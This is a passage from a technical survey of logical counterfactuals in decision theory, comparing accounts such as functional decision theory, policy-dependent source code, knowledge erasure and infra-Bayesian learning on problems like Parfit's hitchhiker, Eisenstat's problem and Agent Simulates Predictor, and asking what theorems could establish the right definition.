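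The same gap affects functional decision theory (FDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. It treats everything that implements this function as giving the same output, for logical rather than causal reasons.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates what is missing with the question of what would change if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Addition might have a single exception, so that it would no longer be associative, since (6288 + 1) + 1047 would still be 7336. The numeral 1048 might refer to some other number, or the right-hand side might be in base 16. Each reading changes different things elsewhere. Similarly, if a decision algorithm returned a different output, its code might contain one exception, its name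 might refer to a different algorithm, or the laws of logic might differ.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* also suggests discarding every imagined world in which one can prove a contradiction, though it calls this idea speculative. But this leaves only the world in which the algorithm returns its actual output. If A() returns 5 in the 5-and-10 problem, this test discards the world where it returns 10, which makes 5 the recommended choice.

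### Parfit's hitchhiker and what to forget

*Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar, 2026) tries to define an intervention on a logical graph precisely. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take the traveller to town only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. Being rescued is worth 1,000 to the traveller, and paying costs 1.

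In the graph, "my algorithm pays" has an arrow to "the driver rescues me", which has an arrow to "I am in town". The traveller decides whether to pay after reaching town, and so has already observed something downstream of the decision. This can't happen in an ordinary causal graph, where everything downstream of an action is in its future. It therefore makes no difference there whether an intervention keeps or discards what the agent knows about downstream facts. In the logical graph it does:

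- If the traveller keeps the observation, the rescue is certain. Paying gives 999 and refusing gives 1,000, so the traveller refuses. The driver predicts this, and leaves such a traveller in the desert with 0.
- If the traveller forgets the observation, setting the node to "pays" leads to a rescue and 999. Setting it to "does not pay" leads to no rescue and 0. The traveller pays.

Hebbar treats cutting the incoming links as a separate choice, which gives four possible definitions. They differ on Parfit's hitchhiker and on a logical version of XOR Blackmail. In this version of XOR Blackmail, the agent finds a proof early in life that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does not affect whether it dies.

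| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver, does not burn the $10 |
| Keep incoming links | Refuses to pay the driver (this is evidential decision theory) | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

Burning the money is still evidence that the agent will live unless the incoming links are cut. Hebbar cuts them in the post's final version of FDT, but is unsure which of the two definitions that forget is better. It is also unclear whether the blackmail could ever arise. In the usual story, the agent learns the either-or statement from a trustworthy predictor's letter, but Hebbar's agent never updates on observations, so it would have to deduce the statement some other way.

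Hebbar bans updating on observations to stop the agent from double-counting its winnings. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. One common rule makes tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails involves two wakings. If she also treats her choice as settling the bet she makes at both wakings, she counts the tails winnings twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1, although she would break even at 2 to 1. Hebbar expects FDT to have this problem by default, as evidential decision theory does. Under the ban, the agent still has to learn from logical arguments, so it may learn from a sum it does in its head but not from one it does on a calculator. Hebbar calls this distinction "arbitrary and ugly".

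Another example shows the advantage of a logical graph over a causal one. Someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each run can press a button. If at least two runs press it, the agent gets $1,000, and if exactly one does, it loses $1. A causal agent treats the other two runs' choices as fixed. If they don't press, pressing costs it $1, and if they do, pressing adds nothing. So it doesn't press, because of a penalty that identical runs could never incur. An agent using the logical graph sets all three choices together, so it compares $1,000 with nothing. Hebbar concedes that FDT also considers logically impossible situations, but finds it much less reasonable to worry about identical runs acting differently.

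### Where the links might come from

Hebbar proposes to define logical causes by conditional independence, the same kind of pattern that people use to infer ordinary causes from statistics. For someone who doesn't know what A() returns, the outputs of two copies of A() are correlated, but they become independent once that person learns what A() returns. This fits a graph in which A() has an arrow to each copy.

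Such patterns can fit more than one graph. If the graph contains only the agent's action and the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a correlation between them fits an arrow in either direction. An agent that chooses by intervening on its action takes one box if the arrow runs from the action to the prediction, but takes both if the arrow is reversed, because the intervention then cuts it. Hebbar grants that independence doesn't always determine the graph, but expects that in a graph with many more facts, some dependence will usually rule out the wrong direction.

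An agent that can't work everything out must already have some model that assigns joint probabilities to logical facts, and it could infer the pattern from those probabilities. But a fact with probability 0 or 1 is independent of everything, so the method fails for facts the agent already knows. The agent would need a way to forget those facts without forgetting how they relate to others, and Hebbar has no specific proposal for this.

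An obvious way to make a logical inductor forget is to return to its prices from an earlier day, but someone has to choose the day. An inductor may learn some of the relevant facts long before it learns how the others depend on them, so different days could produce different graphs.

Hebbar's remaining candidate also works for known facts. Two facts count as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs combined. If one fact takes 300 lines to prove, another takes 400, and both together take 450, their proofs share 250 lines' worth of structure. Since people often become confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, Hebbar would replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which are informal reasons for expecting a claim to be true.

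A commenter objected that this measure can detect only positive dependence. In probability theory, one fact can also make another less likely, but a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove. The measure is also symmetric, so any direction has to come from patterns among several facts. Finally, it applies to what the programs actually return. If A() and its opponent both cooperate, the overlap between the two proofs may show that they are connected, but it doesn't determine what the opponent would do if A() defected. The measure therefore doesn't supply the rule Soares and Fallenstein lacked for passing on changes.

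In practice, Hebbar starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against the expected independence rules, and revises it until it fits. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that a proper formalization would not need this guess. In the 5-and-10 problem the guess is easy. The graph has one arrow, from A() to U(), and setting A() to each value gives 5 and 10. A proof that A() returns 5 can't distort the comparison, because the intervention cuts A() off from the facts that determine its output. The guess is hard for unlabelled duplicates and imperfect predictors, where the graph still depends on someone's judgement.

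### Counterfactual nonrealism

Taylor's proposals avoid impossible antecedents. Her example is a robot that learns that its program is A, takes action X, and later confirms by running A that it returns X. When it acted, the robot felt that it could have taken Y. But a world in which A returns Y is incoherent, and Taylor argues that reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction.

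According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to consider what follows from taking X or Y, and choose the action that guarantees the most utility. Once it knows what it did, the conditional about the other action is vacuously true, but the robot no longer needs it. Taylor regards agents that search for proofs, such as modal UDT, as examples of this approach.

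Nonrealism doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem by itself. A nonrealist agent can still act on spurious proofs, so it also needs a safeguard, such as modal UDT's search order or the chicken rule. Demski thinks nonrealists probably need the chicken rule, which would expose them to the Troll Bridge problem.

The account also can't explain what is wrong with an agent that takes 5. Nonrealists can't make the natural complaint, that this agent would have got 10 if it had taken 10, because they deny that there is any such fact. They can say that other programs take 10 and receive more, and that the agent relied on a self-fulfilling proof, but neither claim is about what this agent would have got by taking 10.

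Demski also objects that even describing an agent as a function of its observations relies on counterfactuals, because the function specifies what the agent would do after observations it never makes. If a predictor pays the agent according to what it would have done had a coin landed the other way, a consistent nonrealist can say only that the predictor performs some calculation, and must deny that any way of doing it is the correct one.

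### A different action means a different program

Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. A policy specifies an action for every possible series of observations, and one program can't implement two policies. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, it would have had a different policy and therefore a different program, say B, and it would have read B instead of A. On this view, the original question is mistaken because it changes the robot's action but not what the robot sees when it reads its code.

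In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose that A() returns 10. To consider taking 5, the agent imagines that it has another program, which returns 5. U() runs that program and pays 5. The agent compares this with 10 and takes 10. A proof that A() returns 10 causes no problem, because it doesn't imply anything about what the other program returns. Taylor concludes that this account doesn't need the chicken rule.

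The difficulty is deciding what else changes along with the program. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes an earlier paper on functional decision theory, in which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar substitution. They argue that the agent must imagine both having another program and that everyone who predicts the old program predicts as if it behaved differently. This brings back the impossible antecedent.

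Taylor responds by following the change backward in time. If the agent's program were B, its programmers would have written B, so something earlier would have been different too, such as a random event or the initial conditions of the universe. A predictor who examined the agent would then have examined B. This keeps the imagined world consistent and handles predictors who learned about the agent by studying it. It may not cover a duplicate that somebody else wrote independently, since a change in one programmer's history need not affect the other programmer's history.

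Demski objects that the imagined world may then be too different from the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path that pays 10 and a right path that pays 5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite all that experience. The most plausible world containing such a program might be one where choices between 5 and 10 hardly ever occur, and where going right is much more likely to pay 100. The agent would then go right because of payoffs in the imagined world, even though going right actually pays 5. Demski admits he is guessing how such an agent would reason, since Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure.

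Taylor replied that the alternative is stranger, because a logical counterfactual supposes that a payoff-maximising program goes right when left is plainly better. Taylor found it easier to believe that an agent that goes right is not a pure maximiser. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example.

A commenter suggested limiting the change by imagining a program A′ that is identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the proposal, and it would presumably keep the imagined world close to the real one. But she had noted that inserting special cases into the code can be "stupid", and that a troll could punish an agent for having them. Taylor thinks the main advantage of policy-dependent source code is that no contradiction prevents a full theory, although she agrees that nobody has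 worked one out.

### Erasing knowledge until several actions are possible

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) also requires consistent alternatives, but looks for them by removing information. Leong contrasts *raw counterfactuals*, which are complete and consistent alternative histories, with the interventions of causal decision theory. A defector who uses an intervention to imagine cooperating imagines someone who is a defector until the decision and then "magically" cooperates. This shortcut is often harmless, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to what the person was like beforehand, so the inconsistency affects the payoff.

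Sometimes an agent knows so much that only one action is consistent with its knowledge. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million must take one box, so asking what it should do has only a trivial answer. Leong's remedy is to erase what the agent knows about its own decision, along with the observation that reveals it. Two kinds of agent are then possible:

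- An agent that takes one box sees the million and receives it.
- An agent that takes both boxes sees an empty box and receives $1,000.

The first does better, so Leong recommends taking one box. But the predictor has to know how an agent that takes both boxes would respond to a full box, which such an agent can never see. Leong therefore has the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that *represents* a full box, which a program can process even if the situation could never arise.

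In the 5-and-10 problem, if an agent knows that it maximises its payoff, taking 10 is the only action consistent with what it knows. Leong has the agent forget everything about itself except that it takes 5 with some probability p and otherwise takes 10. Its expected payoff is then 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes 10 without a chicken rule or any exploration. Leong describes the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten something.

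Someone has to decide what to erase, and the account has no general rule for this. The agent must forget that it is a maximiser but remember that U() returns whatever A() returns. Erasing too much can also leave an action without a definite payoff. In Leong's example, agents that took one box in the transparent-box problem then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while agents that took both choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it maximises its payoff can't tell what it will choose later, so neither of its present options has a single value. Leong therefore evaluates whole policies. The best policy that takes one box earns $1,002,000, and the best that takes both earns $10,001,000, so the agent should take both.

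This approach works best when the payoff depends only on what an agent does or what others predict it will do. Leong extends it to some problems that also reward fast programs, provided a program can work out the best option in time. If no erasure leaves several consistent actions, Leong says there is no decision problem. This is a serious limitation if the aim was to explain claims about what would follow if P equalled NP, where the antecedent may be false whatever anyone forgets about themselves. The choice of what to erase also seems to rely on a prior sense of what could have been different, and Leong later argued that counterfactuals are circular in this way.

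Leong and Hebbar both have the agent forget that it has seen the reward, but for different reasons. Hebbar's traveller forgets being in town and then sets a logical fact to a value that may not be its actual one. Leong's agent forgets enough that each value it considers is consistent with what it still knows.

### Learning guarantees in place of a theory

Kosoy, who developed a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, doubts that agents need a separate account of counterfactuals. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some regularities and leave the rest open. It therefore allows a set of environments, and the agent judges each policy by how well it does in the worst of them. The theory aims to guarantee that if the real world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent will eventually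 do at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

Suppose the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly, and one of its hypotheses is that taking 10 always pays 10. This hypothesis is true, so the guarantee implies that the agent will eventually earn about 10 per round. As in the theory of bounded inductive rationality, a rival hypothesis that taking 10 pays nothing can't prevent this. Newcomb's problem works similarly if one hypothesis is that the prediction always matches the agent's policy. Kosoy also lets agents learn about the results of computations, much as they learn about the rest of their environment, so an agent can discover that some program predicts its actions. In 2020, Kosoy thought an early version of this theory had essentially solved the problem of counterfactuals.

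The guarantee concerns the agent's long-run earnings. It doesn't determine what taking 5 would have paid on a particular occasion, and it doesn't cover a decision that the agent faces only once. It also requires conditions such as the absence of traps, which are mistakes that the agent can't recover from. Kosoy notes that even for ordinary Bayesian learning, feasible algorithms with such guarantees exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as environments with few states.

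Kosoy asked Demski for a problem on which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it doesn't "respect logic", which roughly means being certain of whatever it can prove. Demski had no example, and he doesn't claim that such agents would fail at anything. He thinks it plausible that they would handle Troll Bridge by eventually discarding any hypothesis that does badly on it.

Demski worries that this might solve the problem without explaining the reasoning. A capable learner would presumably use logic somewhere in its thinking, even if its learning rule doesn't refer to proofs. If it crosses the bridge safely, something in that thinking must avoid the Löbian argument, and a guarantee about its total payoff doesn't identify what. Demski thinks this question is important for anyone interested in counterfactuals, though he doesn't insist that building good agents depends on answering it.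 Kosoy, who thinks standards of reasoning should derive from how well an agent achieves its goals, suggested studying Troll Bridge in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would result.

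## What a theorem could establish

A theorem could support an account of logical counterfactuals by guaranteeing something about an agent's earnings. Other theorems might show that nobody can exploit the agent, that only one definition satisfies a list of axioms, that two definitions agree, or that no definition meets every demand. Each would prove that some definition has, or lacks, a formal property. Concluding that the definition is right also requires a premise about the *intended notion*, the informal idea of "what would have happened" that the definition is meant to capture. That premise isn't a theorem, and which premise is needed depends on the kind of result.

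### From a property to the right notion

Most existing results are about payoffs. Fallenstein's theorem, for instance, shows that modal UDT with a strong enough theory gets the best available outcome on any provably extensional problem. This doesn't show that its implications are the right counterfactuals, because an agent can also do well with wrong ones. Its payoff depends only on which action it ranks highest, so the values it assigns to the other actions can be wrong as long as they are lower. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that expects $10 from taking the $10 and wrongly expects a $1,000 fine for taking the $5 makes the best choice every time.

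Demski's Dutch book argument and the logical induction criterion both rule out beliefs that would let someone win money from the agent. Using them to identify the right counterfactuals requires the extra premise that only the right ones escape exploitation. But the inductor with the rich trader also meets the criterion, and the agent that relies on it takes $5 forever. The Dutch book argument also doesn't apply to actions that the agent is certain not to take.

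A uniqueness theorem would show that only one account satisfies certain axioms. Nobody seems to have proved one for logical counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen's theorem is perhaps the closest result, since it identifies the search orders that guarantee the best action for one class of proof-searching agents. But those agents all share a definition of "would", so the theorem doesn't compare rival definitions. Using a uniqueness theorem to choose between accounts would still require the premise that the intended notion satisfies every axiom.

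If two definitions are equivalent and people arrived at them independently, each supports the other. Slepnev's program, arithmetical, and modal versions of UDT agree, but all of them treat "would" as provable implication, so a flaw in that idea would affect them all. Demski's conditions for agreement between LIEDT and LICDT are more interesting because evidential and causal theorists start from opposed ideas. However, both agents also pay a perfect blackmailer.

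An impossibility theorem can end the search for an account of logical counterfactuals that meets every demand, but it doesn't determine which demand to give up. Eisenstat's counterexample to the proof-length conjecture could be turned into a small theorem of this kind.

### Three requirements that conflict

Write φ ⇒ ψ for "if φ were true, ψ would be true". Here are three things one might ask of an account:

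- *Proofs.* If PA proves φ → ψ, then φ ⇒ ψ.
- *Consistency.* No φ has both φ ⇒ ψ and φ ⇒ ¬ψ.
- *Eisenstat's problem.* If the agent took action 1, it would get 10.

The proof and consistency requirements conflict whenever PA refutes the antecedent φ, because PA then proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ. Under the proof requirement, both corresponding counterfactuals must hold, which the consistency requirement forbids.

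One could retreat by applying the requirements only to antecedents that PA does not refute. Proofs and consistency are then compatible, because a theory that proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ also refutes φ. But adding Eisenstat's problem, in the version where the agent's search has no limit, brings back the conflict:

1. PA does not refute "A() = 1", so the restricted requirements apply to it.
2. PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", and therefore "if A() = 1 then U() ≠ 10".
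3. By the proof requirement, the payoff would not be 10 if the agent took action 1.
4. By the judgement about Eisenstat's problem, the payoff would be 10.
5. The consistency requirement doesn't allow both.

For antecedents that PA doesn't refute, an account can satisfy any two of the requirements. Provable implication satisfies the proof and consistency requirements. An intervention that replaces A() with the constant 1 satisfies consistency and gives 10. An account on which everything follows from everything satisfies the proof requirement and gives 10, along with every other number.

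The conflict is sharper under the weaker judgement in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which is only that an account should not be certain of 0. The proof requirement alone violates this judgement. The choice is therefore between respecting every proof and trusting the judgement about this case, and it has little to do with consistency.

The proof requirement follows from two principles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* counts among the minimal ones for ordinary counterfactuals, so it is not peculiar to research on proof-searching agents. *Identity* is φ ⇒ φ. *Right weakening* allows one to replace the consequent of a true counterfactual with anything that consequent entails. If entailment includes whatever PA can prove, and PA proves φ → ψ, then right weakening takes us from φ ⇒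 φ to φ ⇒ ψ.

Anyone who wants the answer 10 must therefore reject one of these principles or use a narrower idea of entailment, on which ψ can follow from φ in arithmetic without following in the sense that matters for counterfactuals. The second option seems better, and accounts based on intervention in effect adopt it, but it requires a rule for which arithmetical consequences still count. Counting only those with short proofs won't give 10, because in the version of Eisenstat's problem with a limited search, the proof of 0 is the short one.

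### What each account gives up

The accounts differ in how they treat refutable antecedents and in what they imply about Eisenstat's problem with an unlimited search.

| Account | When PA refutes the antecedent | Action 1 in Eisenstat's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Provable implication | Drops consistency | 0, keeping proofs |
| Provable implication, only for unrefuted actions | Gives no answer | 0, keeping proofs |
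| Chicken rule with an oracle | Avoids the case for the agent's own actions | 0 for the original agent |
| Conditional expectation in the limit | Undefined | 0, keeping proofs |
| Proof length, original conjecture | Drops long proofs | 0 |
| Proof length, revised conjecture | Drops long proofs | 10, dropping proofs |
| Random true sentences added to the antecedent | Drops proofs | Some weight on 0 and 10 |
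| Counterfactual induction | Drops proofs | Depends on the facts held fixed |
| Intervention on a logical graph | Drops proofs | 10, dropping proofs |
| Demski's compromise | Drops proofs | Allows 10 without requiring it |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | Denies that there is an answer | Denies that there is an answer |
| Policy-dependent source code, or erasing knowledge | Replaces the antecedent | 10, for a different program |
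| Bounded inductive rationality, infra-Bayesianism | Gives no value | Gives no value |

Every account that gives 10 either discards some proofs or evaluates a different program. An account that discards proofs needs another way to constrain its counterfactuals. Candidates are the valuations in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, the generalised probabilities in *Counterfactual Induction* and the link to conditional expectations in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*.

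Giving up too many proofs would also be a mistake, because an agent needs proofs to recognise an unlabelled duplicate. The right requirement is presumably to respect every proof except those that reason backward from an action to its cause, but nobody has defined which proofs those are.

### Validity and computability

Mathematics has sometimes persuaded nearly everyone that a formal definition captures an informal idea. Logical validity is the neatest case. Take arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Informally, such an argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. The logician Georg Kreisel related this idea to two formal definitions in his *squeezing argument*, which, as Dean and Kurokawa (2021) note in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, still plays a role in debates about validity:

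1. If a standard proof system derives the conclusion from the premises, the argument is informally valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If the argument is informally valid, no mathematical structure makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if no structure does so, the proof system derives the conclusion.

The informal notion therefore lies between two formal notions that a theorem shows to be the same. Only the last step, the theorem, is mathematics, while the other two are claims about the informal notion that are hard to deny.

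A soundness and completeness theorem would not by itself decide between formalizations of logical counterfactuals. John Corcoran's proof system for Aristotle's syllogistic, for example, is sound and complete for several semantic systems that are not equivalent to one another, so the theorems don't establish which of those systems, if any, captures what Aristotle meant by a valid deduction.

To squeeze logical counterfactuals in the same way, we would need one condition that everyone accepts as sufficient for φ ⇒ ψ and another that everyone accepts as necessary. Provable implication is the natural candidate for the sufficient condition, but Eisenstat's problem puts it in dispute even for antecedents that PA can't refute. The safest necessary condition is that φ is false or ψ is true, which excludes nothing when φ is false. Every counterfactual about an action the agent didn't take falls between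 the two conditions, and there is no completeness theorem to show that they are equivalent.

Another advantage of computability was that the definitions of a computable function proposed by Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others in the 1930s turned out to describe the same functions, even though they looked nothing alike. There were also many clear cases, such as addition and testing whether a number is prime. Church's Thesis is the claim that these definitions capture everything one can calculate by following a fixed procedure.

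*A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) derives the thesis from postulates about algorithms. Three apply to any classical algorithm: it proceeds in discrete steps, its states are mathematical structures whose particular representation makes no difference, and each step depends on only a bounded part of the current state. A fourth restricts the basic operations the algorithm starts with, since otherwise one could include an uncomputable function among them. Anyone who doubts the thesis now has to say which postulate is wrong.

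Definitions of logical counterfactuals haven't converged like this. They give different answers even for a program as small as Eisenstat's, and causal decision theorists dispute the standard example of two duplicates. Some cases are clear, such as that an agent facing the 5-and-10 problem would get 10 by taking 10, but they do little to narrow the choice of definition. Postulates are also hard to write. We would like to require that changing A()'s output affects only the facts that depend on A(), but "depends on" is the notion we were trying to define.

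### Cox's theorem and its missing assumption

An axiomatic argument can be convincing for decades and still have a gap. The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that anyone who measures beliefs with single numbers must in effect use probabilities. He began with two requirements:

- The belief in "not V" is a function of the belief in V.
- The belief in "V and W" is a function of the belief in V and the belief in W given V.

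The two requirements don't imply the conclusion, as Halpern explains in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, though both seem reasonable to anyone who accepts that beliefs are single numbers. Dubois and Prade found a system of beliefs on a finite set of possibilities that meets both requirements, yet no rescaling turns the system as a whole into probabilities. It takes the smaller of two numbers where probability theory multiplies them. If the belief in V is 0.6 and the belief in W given V is 0.7, the belief in "V and W" is 0.6 instead of 0.42.

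The gap is in a step of Cox's proof that needs F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) for all numbers x, y and z, where F is the rule for combining two beliefs. The requirements guarantee this only for numbers that occur as actual beliefs about a nested series of events. Jeff Paris closes the gap in a rigorous proof by assuming that beliefs of this kind come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers between 0 and 1, which is impossible with finitely many possibilities. Halpern doesn't find the assumption natural, and his counterexample shows that on a finite domain, even an infinitely differentiable F doesn't guarantee Cox's result.

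Later versions of Cox's theorem state their assumptions more openly. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) proves that every "true-false logic under uncertainty" is isomorphic to conditional probability, so any remaining doubt is about the definition of such a logic. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives probabilities from the requirement only that plausible reasoning preserve certain properties of classical propositional logic. A similar approach would be awkward for counterlogicals, because an account of them has to replace classical logic's treatment of a false antecedent.

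A gap in Cox's argument would not have to undermine probability, because people already had other reasons to use it, from frequencies and betting, and agreed in advance on what the theorem should show. A uniqueness theorem for logical counterfactuals would have no such support. If it contained a hidden assumption, perhaps about which antecedents an account must cover, we might have no independent reason to doubt the result.

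### Axioms for interventions

The axioms for causal counterfactuals are a closer comparison. Galles and Pearl introduced composition, effectiveness and reversibility, the axioms that one workshop participant proposed as a test for logical counterfactuals. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), Halpern reviews his earlier proof that these axioms, with a few simpler ones, are complete for causal models whose equations have exactly one solution after every intervention. That is, the axioms imply every formula, in a suitable language, that holds in all such models.

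A completeness theorem shows that a set of axioms fits a class of models, and a different class needs different axioms. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives separate systems for models without feedback, models with unique solutions, and causal models in general. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) does something similar for counterfactuals about simulation programs, and the logic of its most general class of programs is much weaker than that of causal models. None of these theorems could establish which class to use for counterfactuals about the output of A().

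Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a rival definition of ordinary counterfactuals, on which φ ⇒ ψ is true if ψ holds in the closest possible worlds where φ is true. Galles and Pearl claimed that for models without feedback, interventions impose no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's account. This would be an impressive case of independent definitions coinciding. Halpern found that their argument was faulty, but that the claim is correct in a sense if the possible-world models are also restricted in a way that corresponds to the absence of feedback.

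Without that restriction, reversibility can fail. Suppose three switches are all off. In the closest world where switch 1 is on, the others are still off. In the next closest, all three are on, and every other combination is further away. So if 1 and 2 were on, 3 would be on, and if 1 and 3 were on, 2 would be on. Reversibility implies that if 1 were on, 3 would be on, but in the closest world where 1 is on, 3 is off.

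Once feedback is allowed, each kind of model can represent things the other can't, even if every intervention has a unique solution. Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside an axiom about antecedents containing "or", which their language couldn't express. Halpern shows that a proof may need this axiom even when the statement it proves contains no such antecedent. The mistake went unnoticed for some time, and Wikipedia repeated Galles and Pearl's claim without restricting it to models without feedback.

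In a causal model without feedback, every antecedent has a definite outcome, because an intervention replaces the equation for one variable and the remaining equations can still be solved in order. The possible-world models that Halpern matches with causal models likewise contain a world for each combination of values. Logical counterfactuals lack this guarantee. If no world satisfies the antecedent, the counterfactual is vacuously true, both on Halpern's definition and in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025). When A() returns 10, every counterfactual with the antecedent "A() = 5" would then be true, which is the result a theory of logical counterfactuals is meant to avoid.

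One could add impossible worlds, including one in which A() returns 5 and the rest of arithmetic is mostly intact. One would then have to specify which impossible worlds are closest. The axioms hold for many orderings of the worlds, so they don't determine which ordering to use.

### Whether rational choice can fix the logic

One could start from what people use counterfactuals for instead of from axioms. The philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that the role of counterfactuals in deliberation is enough to characterize them, and that principles of conditional logic match principles of rational preference. If so, we could settle disputes about counterfactuals by asking how it is rational to choose.

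To see how such a match might work, suppose an action is worth whatever you would get by taking it, and the alternative is a guaranteed $5.

- If the action would yield $10 and would also yield nothing, you should prefer it to the $5 and prefer the $5 to it. Consistent preferences therefore need consistent counterfactuals.
- If it is neither true that the action would yield $10 nor true that it would yield nothing, neither preference is correct. Being able to compare any two options corresponds to *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either φ ⇒ ψ or φ ⇒ ¬ψ.
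- If two descriptions pick out the same action, you should value them equally. This corresponds to the principle that equivalent antecedents have the same consequences.

Philosophers dispute some of these principles even for possible antecedents. Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle, using the example of two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. It seems wrong to say that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, and equally wrong to say that he wouldn't have been. Stalnaker defended the principle by arguing that it is indeterminate which of the two is true. An argument from preference might favour Stalnaker, but only for someone who already thinks that a rational agent can compare every pair of options.

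Deliberation supports the consistency requirement even for impossible antecedents, at least when they describe an agent's options. An agent choosing between 5 and 10 can't sensibly rank each above the other, even if PA refutes one of the choices.

The principle about equivalent antecedents does not carry over as well. Suppose A() can take $5, $7 or $10, and it takes the $10. PA refutes both "A() = 5" and "A() = 7", so it proves they are equivalent. If equivalent antecedents have the same consequences, taking $5 would be as good as taking $7. One could apply the principle only to equivalences the agent knows when it chooses, but the counterfactuals would then depend on how much the agent has worked out.

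People may not follow this principle for ordinary counterfactuals either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion in which a light is on when two switches are in the same position, and both switches are up. Most people find "if switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" much more acceptable than "if switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off", even though the two antecedents are logically equivalent.

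Inferring counterfactuals from preferences raises a further difficulty. An agent that thinks taking 5 would yield $5 and one that thinks it would yield nothing both take the 10. To tell them apart, we could add a $7 bonus for taking 5. The first would expect $12 and switch, while the second would expect $7 and still take the 10. With an ordinary option, we can often assume that a bonus changes nothing else. Here the bonus changes U(), which A() reasons about, and if A() switches, PA refutes "A() = 10" instead of "A() = 5". We then learn how the agent behaves in a new problem, but not the value of the refuted action in the old one. As with Cox's theorem, the argument needs a rich set of cases that may not exist.

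Some philosophers would reject Bacon's starting point. Bonanno's *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* opposes the common view that deliberation requires counterfactuals. A material conditional can guide a choice as long as the agent's beliefs don't rule out any action, which the chicken rule is meant to ensure for proof-searching agents. If deliberation needs only the material conditional, it can't determine a richer notion.

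On Eisenstat's problem, thinking about choice might seem to favour 10, because a program that returned 1 in place of A() would get 10. Telling the agent that action 1 yields 0 therefore looks like bad advice. A defender of 0 can reply that this program is a different agent, since the actual one takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. Which value is right depends on whether the agent's code stays fixed when we suppose that it acts differently. Bacon's approach was supposed to answer such questions, but here we can't tell which preference is right without already knowing the answer.

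Other antecedents, such as "P equals NP", aren't options anyone can choose, so preferences among actions don't directly constrain what would follow if those antecedents were true.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In a discussion of proof-length counterfactuals, one commenter suggested working directly on problems such as *Agent Simulates Predictor*, because they at least have a kind of win condition. This is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent, and on which Slepnev's chicken-rule agent fails. It is hard for a powerful agent for a simple reason:

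1. The agent runs the predictor's program before choosing, and so learns whether the second box is full.
2. If the agent treats the result as fixed, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 either way.
3. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can work out that an agent of this kind takes both boxes. It leaves the second box empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A much simpler program that always takes one box gets a million. We can judge which program did better by running them and comparing the payoffs, without knowing what would have happened if they had acted differently. Eisenstat's problem has no comparable test of the disputed claim, because his agent never takes action 1.

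The problem also suggests that the agent should regard "the predictor expects one box" as a consequence of "I take one box". On a proof-length account of counterfactuals, this requires a short proof of the implication, which exists only if the agent reasons in a way that the weaker predictor can reason about. So a failure may come from the agent's design, such as its chicken rule, rather than from its definition of "would".

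Success is hard to interpret as well. The program that always takes one box wins without using counterfactuals, so a single problem is a weak test. A larger collection of problems requires deciding which ones are fair, since every decision theory does badly on its own evil problem. Causal decision theorists would add that the agent in step 4 chose correctly given what was already in the boxes, and that its payoff was small because the predictor rewards a different kind of agent.

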